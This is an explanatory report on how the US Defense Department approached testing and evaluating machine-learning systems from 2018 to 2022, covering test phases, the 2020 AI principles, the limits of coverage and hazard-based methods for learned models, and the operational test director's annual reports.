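# How the US Defense Department Tested Machine Learning, 2018–2022

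## How did the Pentagon test its systems, and what did it promise for AI?

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) tests weapons, vehicles and software before its forces depend on them. Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is good enough for its purpose. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). One of them, "reliable", committed it to testing AI throughout its working life. That commitment is hard to keep for machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The department had built its test methods around aircraft, missiles and conventional software, and reviewers inside and outside the department found these methods poorly suited to machine learning.

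### From requirement to fielding

A hypothetical new radar for a fighter aircraft would begin as a requirement, in which its military users write down what it must do. The most important items become key performance parameters. Each parameter usually has a threshold, the least the users will accept, and an objective, the value they would like. One parameter for the radar might be the distance at which it detects an aircraft of a given size, with a threshold of 100 kilometres and an objective of 130.

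A program manager, the official in charge of the purchase, then charters a planning group to write the test and evaluation master plan. From November 2020, the Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020) set the rules for this, replacing parts of a 2015 instruction. The plan has to give the objectives and metrics of the tests, the criteria for entering and leaving each phase, the schedule, the funding, and the decisions that the test data will inform. It also ties the tests to the requirement. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for people who run purchases, the plan connects schedule and resources to key performance parameters, critical technical parameters (engineering measurements such as the radar's power output), and critical operational issues (whether a squadron can do its job with the radar).

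The Department of Defense's *T&E Guidebooks and Companion Guides* describe the test plan as a signed agreement among seven parties, including the program manager, the lead organisations for developmental and operational testing, and the official who decides whether the program may proceed. The signatures matter because they show that the parties agreed on what would count as failure before anyone had seen a result.

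The program moves through decision points called milestones. Work on maturing the technology begins at Milestone A, the program and its main engineering phase formally start at Milestone B, and limited production begins at Milestone C. This summary is simplified. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, described its own sketch of the cycle as "grossly oversimplified" in a supporting document to its *AI Principles*.

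Developmental testing continues throughout development and mainly checks whether the radar meets its technical and contractual requirements. Testers measure detection ranges, trace failures to their causes so that engineers can fix them, check safety, look for vulnerabilities to cyberattack and track whether the radar breaks down less often as the design matures. Both the contractor and the government do this work. The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base does much of it for the Air Force and flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested.

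In operational testing, typical aircrew use the radar in conditions as close as possible to those they expect in combat, and an independent test agency judges whether they can accomplish the mission with it. The agency also assesses suitability (roughly, whether an ordinary unit can keep the radar working), survivability and, for weapons, lethality. A radar can meet every figure in its contract and still do badly in operational testing, for instance because the display confuses pilots under pressure.

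If the radar fails developmental testing, the engineers go back to the design, and if it fails operational testing, it returns to developmental testing. For large programs, federal law bars the department from going beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon's operational test director has reported to Congress. A unit then declares initial operating capability once it can use the radar effectively. Full operational capability may follow years later and, according to the National Academies, marks the completion of testing and development.

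Practice was less uniform than this. The Academies committee found that the Air Force had traditionally tested aircraft in two phases, developmental and operational, that did not overlap. In its 2020 instruction, however, the Department of Defense pressed programs to combine the two and share the data. An urgent purchase did not normally need a master plan, and the Secretary of Defense could put off some of its tests until after fielding. A separate pathway for software called for automated tests, frequent releases and continuous monitoring in operation. Even on the ordinary pathway, the service test agencies had to test any later upgrade that materially changed performance. So the department had some provision for systems that keep changing, and by the end of 2020 it was already loosening the older sequence for software.

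### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the system serve the intended use. For example, a radar's specification might require it to detect a bomber-sized target at 100 kilometres. If it does so in a test, it passes verification. If the squadron mainly needs to detect small drones and the radar misses them, it fails validation even though it meets the specification.

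The department's 2020 instruction roughly follows this division. Developmental testers "verify" compliance with contractual and technical requirements and "validate" that the system functions in a mission context. Someone must also verify and validate test tools, such as a simulator that stands in for enemy aircraft, and then accredit them, which means officially accepting them for that use. Defence writers often abbreviate test, evaluation, verification and validation as TEVV.

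### Who does what

The program office funds and manages the tests, so the people who most need the radar to succeed have a large say in how it is tested. Several other bodies counterbalance their influence.

Each service has its own operational test agency, independent of the program office, which plans and runs the operational tests and writes the evaluation. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a post set by federal law, oversees this work and advises the Secretary of Defense, but does not normally run tests. The director keeps an oversight list of the major programs defined by law and any others the director adds, for example because Congress takes a strong interest. For each program on the list, the director must approve the operational test plan in writing before testing starts, decides how many units, such as radars, the program must buy for the tests, and reports independently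 to the department's leaders and to Congress.

Developmental testing has weaker central control. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets the policy for it and has a developmental test office on staff. That office used to report to the under secretary for acquisition, and in a 2011 charter the Department of Defense assigned it to monitor programs' developmental testing and lead the test profession. Under the 2020 instruction, the research and engineering under secretary approves the developmental part of the master plan only for the top category of programs, and reviews and advises on the lower categories. An under secretary with a serious objection to the plan may brief the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but this does not halt the program.

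Congress tasked the Test Resource Management Center, also on the research and engineering side, with supplying test technology to the department's major ranges and facilities, of which the Defense Innovation Board counted 23. By 2019 the center had started work on tools for testing autonomy and AI. The newer Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had a different mission, to speed up the adoption of AI across the department. By 2019 it had made AI testing one of its priorities, was paying for test tools, and was building a shared computing environment where the services could train and test models. It had no power to approve test plans: in the responsibilities section of its 2020 instruction, the Department of Defense assigned duties only to the operational test director and the under secretary for research and engineering.

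### What a learned model is

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data. If the department wanted software to find vehicles in aerial video, a conventional programmer would try to write rules about edges, shapes and shadows, while a machine-learning engineer would start with a large set of images in which people have marked the vehicles.

The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern neural network has millions of them. The parameters start out more or less arbitrary, so the model's predictions are useless at first. The training software runs a batch of images through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the human labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The engineers may then freeze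 the parameters and run the model on new images, a step called inference. If performance drops in use, they collect new examples and train the model again. Some models keep learning while in use, so the system being tested keeps changing.

Engineers hold back part of the data because a model's score on its training images can be misleading. The model may have fitted accidents of the collection (for example, if every truck happened to stand on a road) or memorised particular pictures. Images not used in training give a fairer estimate of its performance. Teams often divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. Despite its name, the validation set has little to do with validation in the engineer's sense above. A test harness is software that automatically runs a model on the held-back data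 and scores the output.

Public contests made this practice routine in computer vision. In the ImageNet challenge, an annual object-recognition competition that ran from 2010 to 2017, the organisers kept the test labels secret and entrants sent their results to a central server for scoring. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet failed to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images. The National Academies committee put it more than 10.8 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, a margin that is believable because the labels were secret.

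A held-back set protects against memorising, but it doesn't show how a model will handle kinds of images that are missing from both portions of the data. The committee called a data set sound if every sample is a legitimate example of the input, and complete if the samples cover all the inputs the model could meet. Ten thousand accurately labelled pictures of trucks in a sunny desert are sound but very incomplete. A model that learned from them may pass its test on other sunny desert pictures and then fail in snow. This gap between the conditions in the data and the conditions in use is called distribution shift.

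### From Project Maven to the CDAO

The organisations and promises came in quick succession:

- In 2017 the department started Project Maven, its pathfinder AI program, which applied machine learning to recognising objects in imagery.
- In 2018 it set up the JAIC. The same year the Secretary of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board to draft ethical principles for AI, as Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, reported.
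- On 31 October 2019 the board issued its proposals, after hearing more than 100 experts and receiving almost 200 pages of public comment. It could only advise.
- On 24 February 2020 the department, under Secretary Mark Esper, adopted five principles, with changes to the board's wording.
- In 2022 the department merged the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO.

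### What "reliable" committed the department to

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists five principles for both combat and non-combat uses of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "reliable", the department promised that its AI capabilities would have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that their "safety, security, and effectiveness" would be "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles".

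That sentence holds four commitments that an outsider could in principle check. The first is to define each system's uses, because a tester cannot choose representative data until somebody has written down the task and the conditions. A tester can work with "finds wheeled vehicles in daylight video from this camera, at these altitudes," but hardly with "supports surveillance." The promise also covers only the defined use, so it does not apply when a commander runs the daylight model on night footage.

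Safety, security and effectiveness require different tests. Safety concerns harm to people around the system. Security covers ordinary cyberattacks and inputs an enemy designs to fool the model. In the department's test vocabulary, effectiveness means success in the mission, and a good score on images withheld from training is only part of the evidence for that.

Assurance is broader than testing. It means justified confidence in a system, and test results provide part of the justification. Engineers often present it as an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Assurance can also continue during operation through run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a learned controller and switches control to a trusted backup before the controller crosses a safety limit.

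The phrase about entire life cycles is probably the hardest for the department to fulfill. The conventional test sequence ends, apart from later tests of upgrades, but testing has no end point for a model that engineers retrain every few months. Each retraining produces a new version with different parameters, which may have its own faults.

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* had proposed slightly different wording, with "domain of use" where the department put "uses", and "robustness" where the department put "effectiveness". The department may have preferred "effectiveness" because operational testers already knew how to work with the term. But robustness, the capacity to keep working when conditions or inputs are unusual, is closer to what learned models tend to lack, and "domain" suggests an environment as well as a task. The department's announcement does not explain the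 changes.

The text also sets no threshold for acceptable performance, such as how many missed vehicles are too many. The board's seventh recommendation was that the research and engineering office explore how to craft benchmarks for AI performance, which implies that good ones were lacking. The text includes no test method either, although the board had urged the department to use or improve its existing procedures and, where necessary, build new infrastructure, with the developmental test office in the lead. Nor does the text assign the testing to anyone. The department made the JAIC the "focal point for coordinating implementation" of the principles, but this did not make it responsible for testing.

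One can defend this vagueness, since a principle that covers both maintenance forecasts and target recognition could not sensibly set a single error rate. The board thought that the level of assurance should rise with the stakes, and that a use with no life, well-being or property at risk might need none. On this view, the figures belong in each program's requirements and master plan, as they do for the radar. But AI was mostly not arriving through programs of that kind. The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had not yet acquired modern AI through the standard process for major programs. Its AI had come in as research projects, demonstrations, prototypes and upgrades to existing systems, with ad hoc test procedures. Such a project might never have a signed master plan, where the threshold, the method and the name of the tester would normally be recorded.

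## Why did established test and verification methods not fit learned models?

An AI project with a signed master plan still needed a way to test whether its model was good enough. The available methods came from hardware and conventional software, and the first broad review of the department's position on AI gave a bleak assessment of how well they applied to learned models.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress had ordered a study of AI. In December 2018 the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, asked the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, for a similar independent assessment. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 59 interviews inside the department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They concluded that AI testing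 was "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications, particularly safety-critical ones, and that the problem was not unique to the Pentagon.

In 16 of the federal interviews, technical staff told the team that the AI community had no reliable methods for testing AI systems. One interviewee still thought the department should take more risks with AI whose safety nobody could guarantee. Another guessed that the big AI companies had better private methods, but the company interviews did not support this.

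The RAND team acknowledged that it had not interviewed the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies or the other federally funded research centres. This left out the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit whose staff were writing about the same problem in 2019. The team also struggled to get interviews in industry. It tested no systems itself, so "nowhere close" rests on the informed opinions of many people rather than on measurement. Taking the older methods one at a time makes the reasons for those opinions clearer.

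### Tracing requirements to code

If a radar's specification requires the display to warn the pilot when an aircraft comes within 100 kilometres, engineers break this into smaller requirements (measure the distance, compare it with the limit, draw the symbol) and record which piece of code carries out each one and which test checks it. They can then find requirements that still lack code, as well as code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. When a test fails, they can use the record to find the few lines that need fixing.

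These methods assume that somebody can state the behaviour as rules and that identifiable code carries out each rule. A learned truck detector has no hand-written rules. Engineers who trace the requirement "find trucks" arrive at a short general-purpose routine that multiplies and adds, plus a file of parameters, and no engineer could state the purpose of any one parameter. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a study of how to test neural networks, pointed out that developers shape the learned rules only indirectly, through the data and the layout of the network. Tracing code back to requirements fails too. If the model has learned to respond to roads instead of trucks, there is no stray line of code for a reviewer to find.

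One could try to extend the trail into the training data. Tarraf and colleagues thought both the data and the model needed verification, but conceded in a footnote that it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve.

Requirements for learned models were also difficult to write. Suppose a set of satellite pictures contains ten missile launchers. One model flags five objects, all of them launchers, so it has perfect precision (everything it flags is right) but a recall of only 50 per cent, because it misses half the launchers. A second model flags 30 objects, nine of them launchers, so it has a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent. A requirement to "detect launchers" doesn't specify whether to favour precision or recall. The RAND team cited congressional testimony by Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, that commercial search tools favour precision,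 and observed that an analyst hunting for launchers would usually prefer recall. As late as 2023, the National Academies committee called the question of which requirements to test against a "fundamental and persistent challenge".

### Code coverage

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Statement coverage counts the lines run. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every decision both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage, which civil aviation guidance requires for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, is stricter still. Testers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "sound the alarm if the aircraft is low and the wheels are up", three tests are enough: low with wheels up (alarm), low with wheels down (silence), and high with wheels up (silence). The first two differ only in the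 wheels, and the first and third only in the height.

The method rests on a sensible idea, that a fault in a line no test has run will stay hidden. But it presumes that the program's behaviour is in its lines and decisions. A very small neural network is enough to show the trouble with that. Let the network decide whether an object in a picture is a truck, using two numbers between 0 and 1: the object's length and the brightness of the picture. It has two internal units, called neurons, and a final score:

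- first neuron = length − 0.4, or 0 if the result is negative
- second neuron = brightness − 0.9, or 0 if the result is negative
- score = first neuron − 10 × second neuron − 0.1

The program answers "truck" if the score is above zero. Here are four tests of it.

| Test | Length | Brightness | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: truck, medium light | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | truck |
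| B: car, medium light | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | not a truck |
| C: truck, bright light | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | truck |
| D: truck, glare | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.2 | not a truck |

Programmers would normally write one routine to serve both neurons. Tests A and B alone then run every line and take every decision both ways. Each decision contains a single condition, so the two tests also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage. The coverage report shows 100 per cent on every measure and both answers are correct, yet the network fails to detect a truck in glare. The fault is in the number 10, which the coverage tool counts as data. If an engineer changes the 10 to a 1, test D passes, with no change to the code or the coverage report.

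Pei and colleagues found the same behaviour in real networks. They tested 15, for tasks that included recognising images, steering cars and detecting malicious software. In most of them, one randomly chosen input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. Ten inputs also ran all the code and activated at most 34 per cent.

The same group proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code. Their tool takes several networks trained separately for the same task and adjusts an input until their outputs differ, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had not. When the outputs differ, at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand. The tool found thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered correctly on a picture of a road but turned the wrong way into the guardrail on a slightly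 darker copy. Later researchers built other measures on this idea. One, DeepCover, adapts modified condition/decision coverage by treating the neurons in one layer as the conditions for neurons in the next, according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

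These measures are useful for finding inputs that nobody thought to try, but they are weak as a pass mark. In the small network, tests A, B and C together activate both neurons and give three correct answers, yet the glare fault remains. Activating a neuron once is not enough to check it, because its effect depends on how strongly it fires and on what the other neurons are doing at the time.

### Setting rigour by hazard

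Under MIL-STD-882E, the department's 2012 system safety standard, the analysis and testing a program must do for each software function depend on two ratings. Safety engineers rate the worst harm a failure could cause, from negligible to catastrophic, and how much control the software has, up to acting with no chance for a person to step in. The two ratings combine into an index. At the most critical level, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and do in-depth safety testing. At the lowest level that still counts as safety-related, only safety testing is required.

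The standard's drafters chose this approach because they thought it very hard to estimate the probability that a single software function would fail. They relied on careful work instead of a measured failure rate, assuming that people who examine the design and code closely enough will find the mistakes.

The first half of the procedure works for learned models with little trouble. A truck detector that prompts an analyst to look at a picture ranks below one that steers a missile, as it should. The second half mostly doesn't work. Reviewers can check the multiplying and adding line by line and find no errors, as in the small network above, but they learn almost nothing from reading several million parameters. Of the work required at the top level, only the testing directly examines what the model has learned. The 2012 standard has no specific tasks for the more likely sources of error, such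 as mislabelled pictures or a data set with no snow in it. A program's staff could therefore do everything required at the highest level and learn little more about their model than if they had done the minimum.

A failure rate is often easier to measure for a learned model than for conventional software. A tester can run ten thousand labelled pictures through a truck detector and count the misses. The resulting rate applies to pictures of that kind, so the remaining question is whether they resemble what the detector would see on the battlefield.

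Engineers also check safety-critical control software with mathematical proof or very large numbers of simulated runs. Tarraf and colleagues thought both would be hard to apply to AI. Proof methods typically do not scale to big systems, and simulation has little theory to justify confidence in its results. Each can also leave out some part of the real world that turns out to matter.

### Experiments that predict between test points

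No test range can fly a radar against every target in every condition, so testers choose a few conditions and infer the rest. They might pick three factors, such as altitude, target size and rain, and set each one high or low, which makes eight combinations. They fit a statistical model to the eight results and use it to predict how the radar will perform at an altitude in the middle. This is reasonable for a radar because the returning signal weakens with distance in a known way, and nobody expects detection to collapse at one altitude halfway between two good ones.

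The method relies on testers knowing which factors matter, and on performance changing fairly smoothly between the points they test. Neither is certain with a learned model. The factor that matters may be one that no tester would list, such as the texture of the road surface under the trucks in the training pictures. Performance can also change abruptly between test points, as the darkened road picture showed.

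Statisticians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon on operational testing, argued in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) that black-box systems prevent testers from drawing inferences about scenarios they have not tested. They proposed obtaining a model of what drives the system's decisions, either from its design or by probing it with data, and checking that model before using it to make predictions. Testers could then generalize from designed experiments again, but they would have to validate the model as well as the system. This approach had not become routine five years later. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the problems with black-box AI components.

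### Certifying a frozen version

A conventional program tests and approves one particular version of a system. Engineers control the configuration tightly, so that the radar in the squadron matches the radar that passed testing. When they change something, they work out which other parts depend on it and rerun the tests for those parts, so a small change needs only a small retest.

A program can freeze a learned model in the same way, but cameras, landscapes and enemy camouflage change while the model does not, a problem called distribution shift. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that fielded systems might need retraining every few days or even every few hours to keep up their performance. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so an engineer can no longer argue that a change to one module does not affect the others. Two of RAND's federal interviewees concluded that testers would have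 to repeat the whole evaluation after each retraining.

Retesting a learned model also takes more work than the original test. The National Academies committee described what it requires for the Air Force in the chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Someone has to detect in operation that the model has drifted from its expected performance, capture the data that caused the drift, retrain the model, and test the new version on the old conditions as well as the new ones. Aircraft would need equipment to record suitable data and a way to send it home. Commercial companies do this over fast, constant connections, which forward bases in a war may not have. The committee expected that some units would have to retrain and retest models in the field, and that someone would later have to bring the different versions back together. Certifying one fixed configuration is of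 limited help when several units might each have a slightly different model.

### One phase after another

The split between developmental and operational testing assumes that engineers can mostly answer the technical question (does the radar meet its specification?) before crews take up the mission question (can a squadron fight with it?). For a learned model, the two questions overlap. The data have to come from the operating environment, or something close to it, so the environment affects the design from the start. If operational testers find that the model fails in dust, developers have to collect dusty pictures, retrain it, and return to developmental testing.

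Tate, writing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, had already argued in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that the normal sequence of tests could not be effective for a system whose dependability rests on its own decision processes. The National Academies committee reached a similar view of the Air Force's test phases. It wrote that processes with a clear line between the two kinds of testing had worked well on most weapons for 70 years, but were not designed for AI and "consequently fail". One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

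Testing in phases also divides the evidence among the contractor, the developmental testers and the operational testers. These organisations have different aims and their tests differ in realism, so results from one phase are hard to combine with results from the next, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes. This matters more for a learned model than for a radar, because an operational tester can learn a lot about a radar from the outside. To judge whether a model's good score will carry over to a new place, the tester needs to know what was in the training data, and that knowledge stays with the company that built the model. At Sandia National Laboratories, Smith, Martinez and colleagues wrote in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that assessors typically receive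 the documentation and the finished system, while the decisions that shaped the model came earlier and are hard to reconstruct from the system. Porter and colleagues reported that several systems had already become black boxes to testers for purely commercial reasons, and they wanted the department to obtain rights to the decision software and its data. The department may also hold mission data that would improve the model but that it cannot share with the developer.

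The Air Force had a precedent for mixing developmental and operational testing. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a combined force tests updates to aircraft software, and its command rotates between the developmental and operational sides. The National Academies committee suggested it as a reference point. So the objection is more to separating the two phases than to what each one tests.

### Four meanings of "nondeterministic"

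People often call AI non-deterministic when explaining why it is hard to test. The National Academies committee, for instance, counts "probabilistic or statistically predictable (i.e., non-deterministic) behavior" among AI's major differences from older systems. The term covers several unrelated things, and testers have to deal with each differently.

Training the same network twice on the same pictures usually produces two different models, because the parameters start at random values and the software shuffles the pictures into random batches. Changes between versions of the software libraries add more variation, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* points out. Two such models may have the same average score but make different mistakes, so a test result for one model doesn't transfer to another trained the same way.

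Models that keep learning after fielding can change after they have been tested, but they were rare in this period. Tarraf and colleagues explained that models normally learn offline, from stored data, and they put systems that learn in real time in the "distant future". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding work on such systems. Discussions of "continuous learning" in defence often confuse them with models that engineers retrain every month. A retrained model stays fixed between updates, so testers can check each new version before release, but they may have no chance to do so with a model that updates itself in the field.

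Small changes in the input can flip the output. In the network above, a truck at brightness 0.92 scores 0.1 and is classified as a truck, but at 0.94 it scores −0.1 and is not. The same picture gives the same answer every time, but the network's behavior looks random in the field because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. An enemy who understands the effect can exploit it by deliberately altering the input. RAND's team asked eight federal interviewees about such attacks, and all eight thought them a serious problem without a clear technical solution.

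The last meaning concerns hardware. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the final digits. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and may not always do them in the same order. A difference in the sixteenth digit almost never matters, but it can change the result for a case on the threshold, such as the truck at brightness 0.93, whose exact score is zero. Moving a model from a laboratory machine to a smaller computer on an aircraft can cause larger differences, particularly if engineers store the parameters with fewer digits to make the model fit. Testers should therefore run the model on the hardware it will use.

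Nondeterminism explains less of the poor fit between established test methods and learned models than is often claimed. A network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If it gives a picture a score of 0.8 for "truck", it will give 0.8 again on the next run, so the score does not mean that it is guessing. The exceptions are models whose designers add a random step, such as text generators that pick the next word at random. Older systems also have randomness, such as noise in radar receivers, and testers have long dealt with it by repeating trials. The harder problem is that even when a model always repeats its answers, nobody can predict its answer to an input they have not tried.

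### Judgement and measurement

Other reviewers followed RAND. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the President. In its final report of March 2021, quoted in the National Academies study, the commission wrote that traditional testing was "inefficient" at giving the assurance AI needed and that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". It recommended that every military service build a testing framework covering requirements, development, deployment, training and maintenance, with monitoring of the system in use. The Academies committee adopted that recommendation. A few months before the commission reported, the consultancy WestExec Advisors had published a paper on adapting the department's testing to machine learning. The paper cited the brittleness of the models and the availability of data, according to *Defense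 Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they did not work in isolation. The field was small, and its members read and advised one another. The Academies committee built on the commission's work. Jane Pinelis of the JAIC, who spoke at the launch of the WestExec paper, had earlier co-authored *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The operational test director's office, which the next section covers, drew on the same institute.

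The measured evidence is narrower and comes mostly from laboratories. Repeatable measurements show that code coverage reveals little about a network and that small changes flip its answers. The

second finding had a large academic literature behind it by 2019. The argument about frozen versions rests partly on logic, though the evidence for how often models are retrained comes from interviews. Experienced people who had watched the Air Force try the division into phases judged that it fails. The committee noted that ad hoc testing and the lack of formal guidance had complicated its efforts to evaluate current methods. The argument about MIL-STD-882E is based on what the standard requires people to examine.

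There are few known cases of a military model that passed the older tests, went into service, and then failed for a reason those tests could not have caught. One innocent explanation is that hardly any model had gone through the full sequence, because the Air Force's AI had bypassed the standard process for major programs. The models were also hard to find. Porter and colleagues recounted that when the JAIC asked acquisition programs whether they involved AI, none answered, although the JAIC's own count ran to several hundred. Budget worries or politics may have kept some programs from answering, but without a list of its AI systems, the department could not tabulate their failures.

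### What still applied

The same paper also gave the best reply to the sceptics, arguing that, at the highest level, AI doesn't change what a test is for. Testers still identify the system's tasks, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and select test points from which they can generalise. AI does change how well the usual techniques serve each step. The National Academies committee, though it criticised the phases, similarly held that the systems engineering principles behind earlier aircraft and weapons applied equally to AI. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's call for an entirely new type of testing, and the evidence favours the more modest position.

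Of the established methods, statistical testing works best on learned models. A tester who draws pictures at random from the conditions of use can estimate a model's error rate without knowing how the model works internally or assuming that its performance changes smoothly. The estimate covers only the conditions sampled, and the number of pictures needed rises steeply when the acceptable error rate is very low, but neither limit is specific to AI. The estimate also depends on a representative sample, and no one can collect one for a war that has not started.

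System safety still applies at the level of the whole system. Engineers can ask what happens if the truck detector is wrong, whatever the reason, and then limit the damage by keeping an analyst in the loop or having an independent monitor check a learned controller. Realistic trials also remain useful, because operational testers never relied on reading the code. Conventional software was never as well understood as comparisons with learned models imply. Tarraf and colleagues called testing it an open problem too, particularly for programs with many lines of code or a long history of updates.

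Methods that analyze a program's internal structure lose the most effectiveness on learned models. They are also the cheapest way to gain confidence about rare and dangerous situations that a tester cannot safely stage, so losing them matters most for systems where a mistake would kill someone. For those systems, Porter and colleagues proposed an approach borrowed from the training of doctors. The department would teach a system all its skills but field only the least risky one, under supervision, and have the system record what it would have done with the others. Testers would compare those records with what happened and widen the system's authority only as the results justified it.

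## What did the operational test director say about AI?

Unlike RAND and the National Academies, which could only advise the department, the Pentagon's operational test director could refuse to approve a test plan. He also reported to Congress every year on how well the department tested its systems. He was therefore the official best placed to object if the department adopted AI faster than it tested it.

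The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is known as DOT&E. Robert Behler became director in late 2017 and signed the annual reports for fiscal years 2018, 2019 and 2020 (a US fiscal year ends on 30 September). The staff finished the 2021 report before the arrival of the next director, Nickolas Guertin, who signed the 2022 report.

### Behler's three reports

In DOT&E's *FY 2018 Annual Report*, dated December 2018, Behler listed "autonomy and artificial intelligence" among new technologies, alongside hypersonic weapons, directed energy and quantum systems. He wrote that testing them would take better infrastructure, "novel T&E methods" and new skills, and he promised guidance on evaluating them in operational tests.

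Behler also offered some reassurance, writing that the department had tested and fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades and that his office was developing operational test standards for them under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. That experience helps less with machine learning than it might seem to, because a weapon can act on its own by following hand-written rules rather than a learned model. Behler did not distinguish between the two.

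AI was also not yet among the 23 focus areas listed in *T&E Resources*, the part of DOT&E's 2018 report on facilities and equipment. Those areas ranged from hurricane damage at Florida bases to a manikin for measuring soldiers' injuries. Elsewhere in the report, the office treated AI as something that would change cyber operations, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

Behler wrote less about AI a year later. In DOT&E's *FY 2019 Annual Report*, dated 20 December 2019, he said only that his office and the Test Resource Management Center had "funded more research into artificial intelligence and machine-learning test methodologies", without giving an amount or naming a project. He listed his "greatest challenges" as cybersecurity, realistic test conditions and space systems. His introduction did not mention the AI principles that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed seven weeks earlier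 or RAND's bleak assessment, published the same year.

Behler made his strongest statement in his last report, DOT&E's *FY 2020 Annual Report*, where he wrote that the work ahead would "demand a skillset that does not exist in DoD today". The same sentence lists building cybersecurity test tools and understanding how adversaries attack, along with the ability to "adopt, test, and manage" systems that use AI and machine learning. Read literally, the claim is too strong, since the JAIC had made AI testing a priority by 2019. It is more plausible as a judgement about the test workforce as a whole.

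Behler did not think the department could fix this by hiring, because private companies would always offer better salaries, locations and flexibility. He proposed a research centre spread over several universities, with experts the department could call on. He called it a "cyber" centre, so AI testing would have been at most one of its jobs.

He also reported first steps towards merging developmental and operational testing, which suit learned models badly when kept separate. His aim was speed. Based on programs including a bomber, two helicopters and two torpedoes, he wrote that the department could cut the time to field major weapons by as much as 40 per cent. He still wanted a dedicated operational test at the end. His argument did not involve machine learning, but sharing data between the phases would have made AI easier to test.

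### The study of the test ranges

At the end of fiscal 2020, Behler's office asked the National Academies whether the department's test ranges, the land, sea and airspace where it tries out weapons, would be adequate for operational testing between 2025 and 2035. Behler's "admittedly unscientific observation" was that most of them dated from around the Second World War and had received their last major update in the 1980s.

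The Academies split the work between two teams. One studied the ranges' physical condition and instruments and published its report in September 2021. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2021 summarises the five main recommendations: ranges able to test a whole chain of systems from sensor to weapon, a better process for setting range requirements, wider use of simulation, shared digital infrastructure, and a new funding model. All five could help with testing AI, but none is specific to it.

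The second team's list included artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, along with hypersonic and directed-energy weapons. The team's report, finished in August 2022, is the part of the study most likely to judge whether the ranges could test AI, but it is classified. The office has said publicly only that the report covers, among other things, gaps in testing caused by new technologies.

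### A plan, a new division and a roadmap

In January 2021 the office released a five-year science and technology plan. It put AI under next-generation test capabilities, one of five focus areas. The others were software and cybersecurity, integrated testing over a system's life, digital tools, and the workforce. DOT&E's *Introduction* to the fiscal 2021 report said that AI and five other kinds of technology "will challenge DOD's T&E capacity, facilities, and methodologies". Behler had written something similar in 2018.

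The office reorganised in the summer of 2021, creating a division for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, with people working full-time to find gaps in operational testing and propose ways to fill them. The division's first assignments included guidance on cybersecurity tests and on checking simulations against reality.

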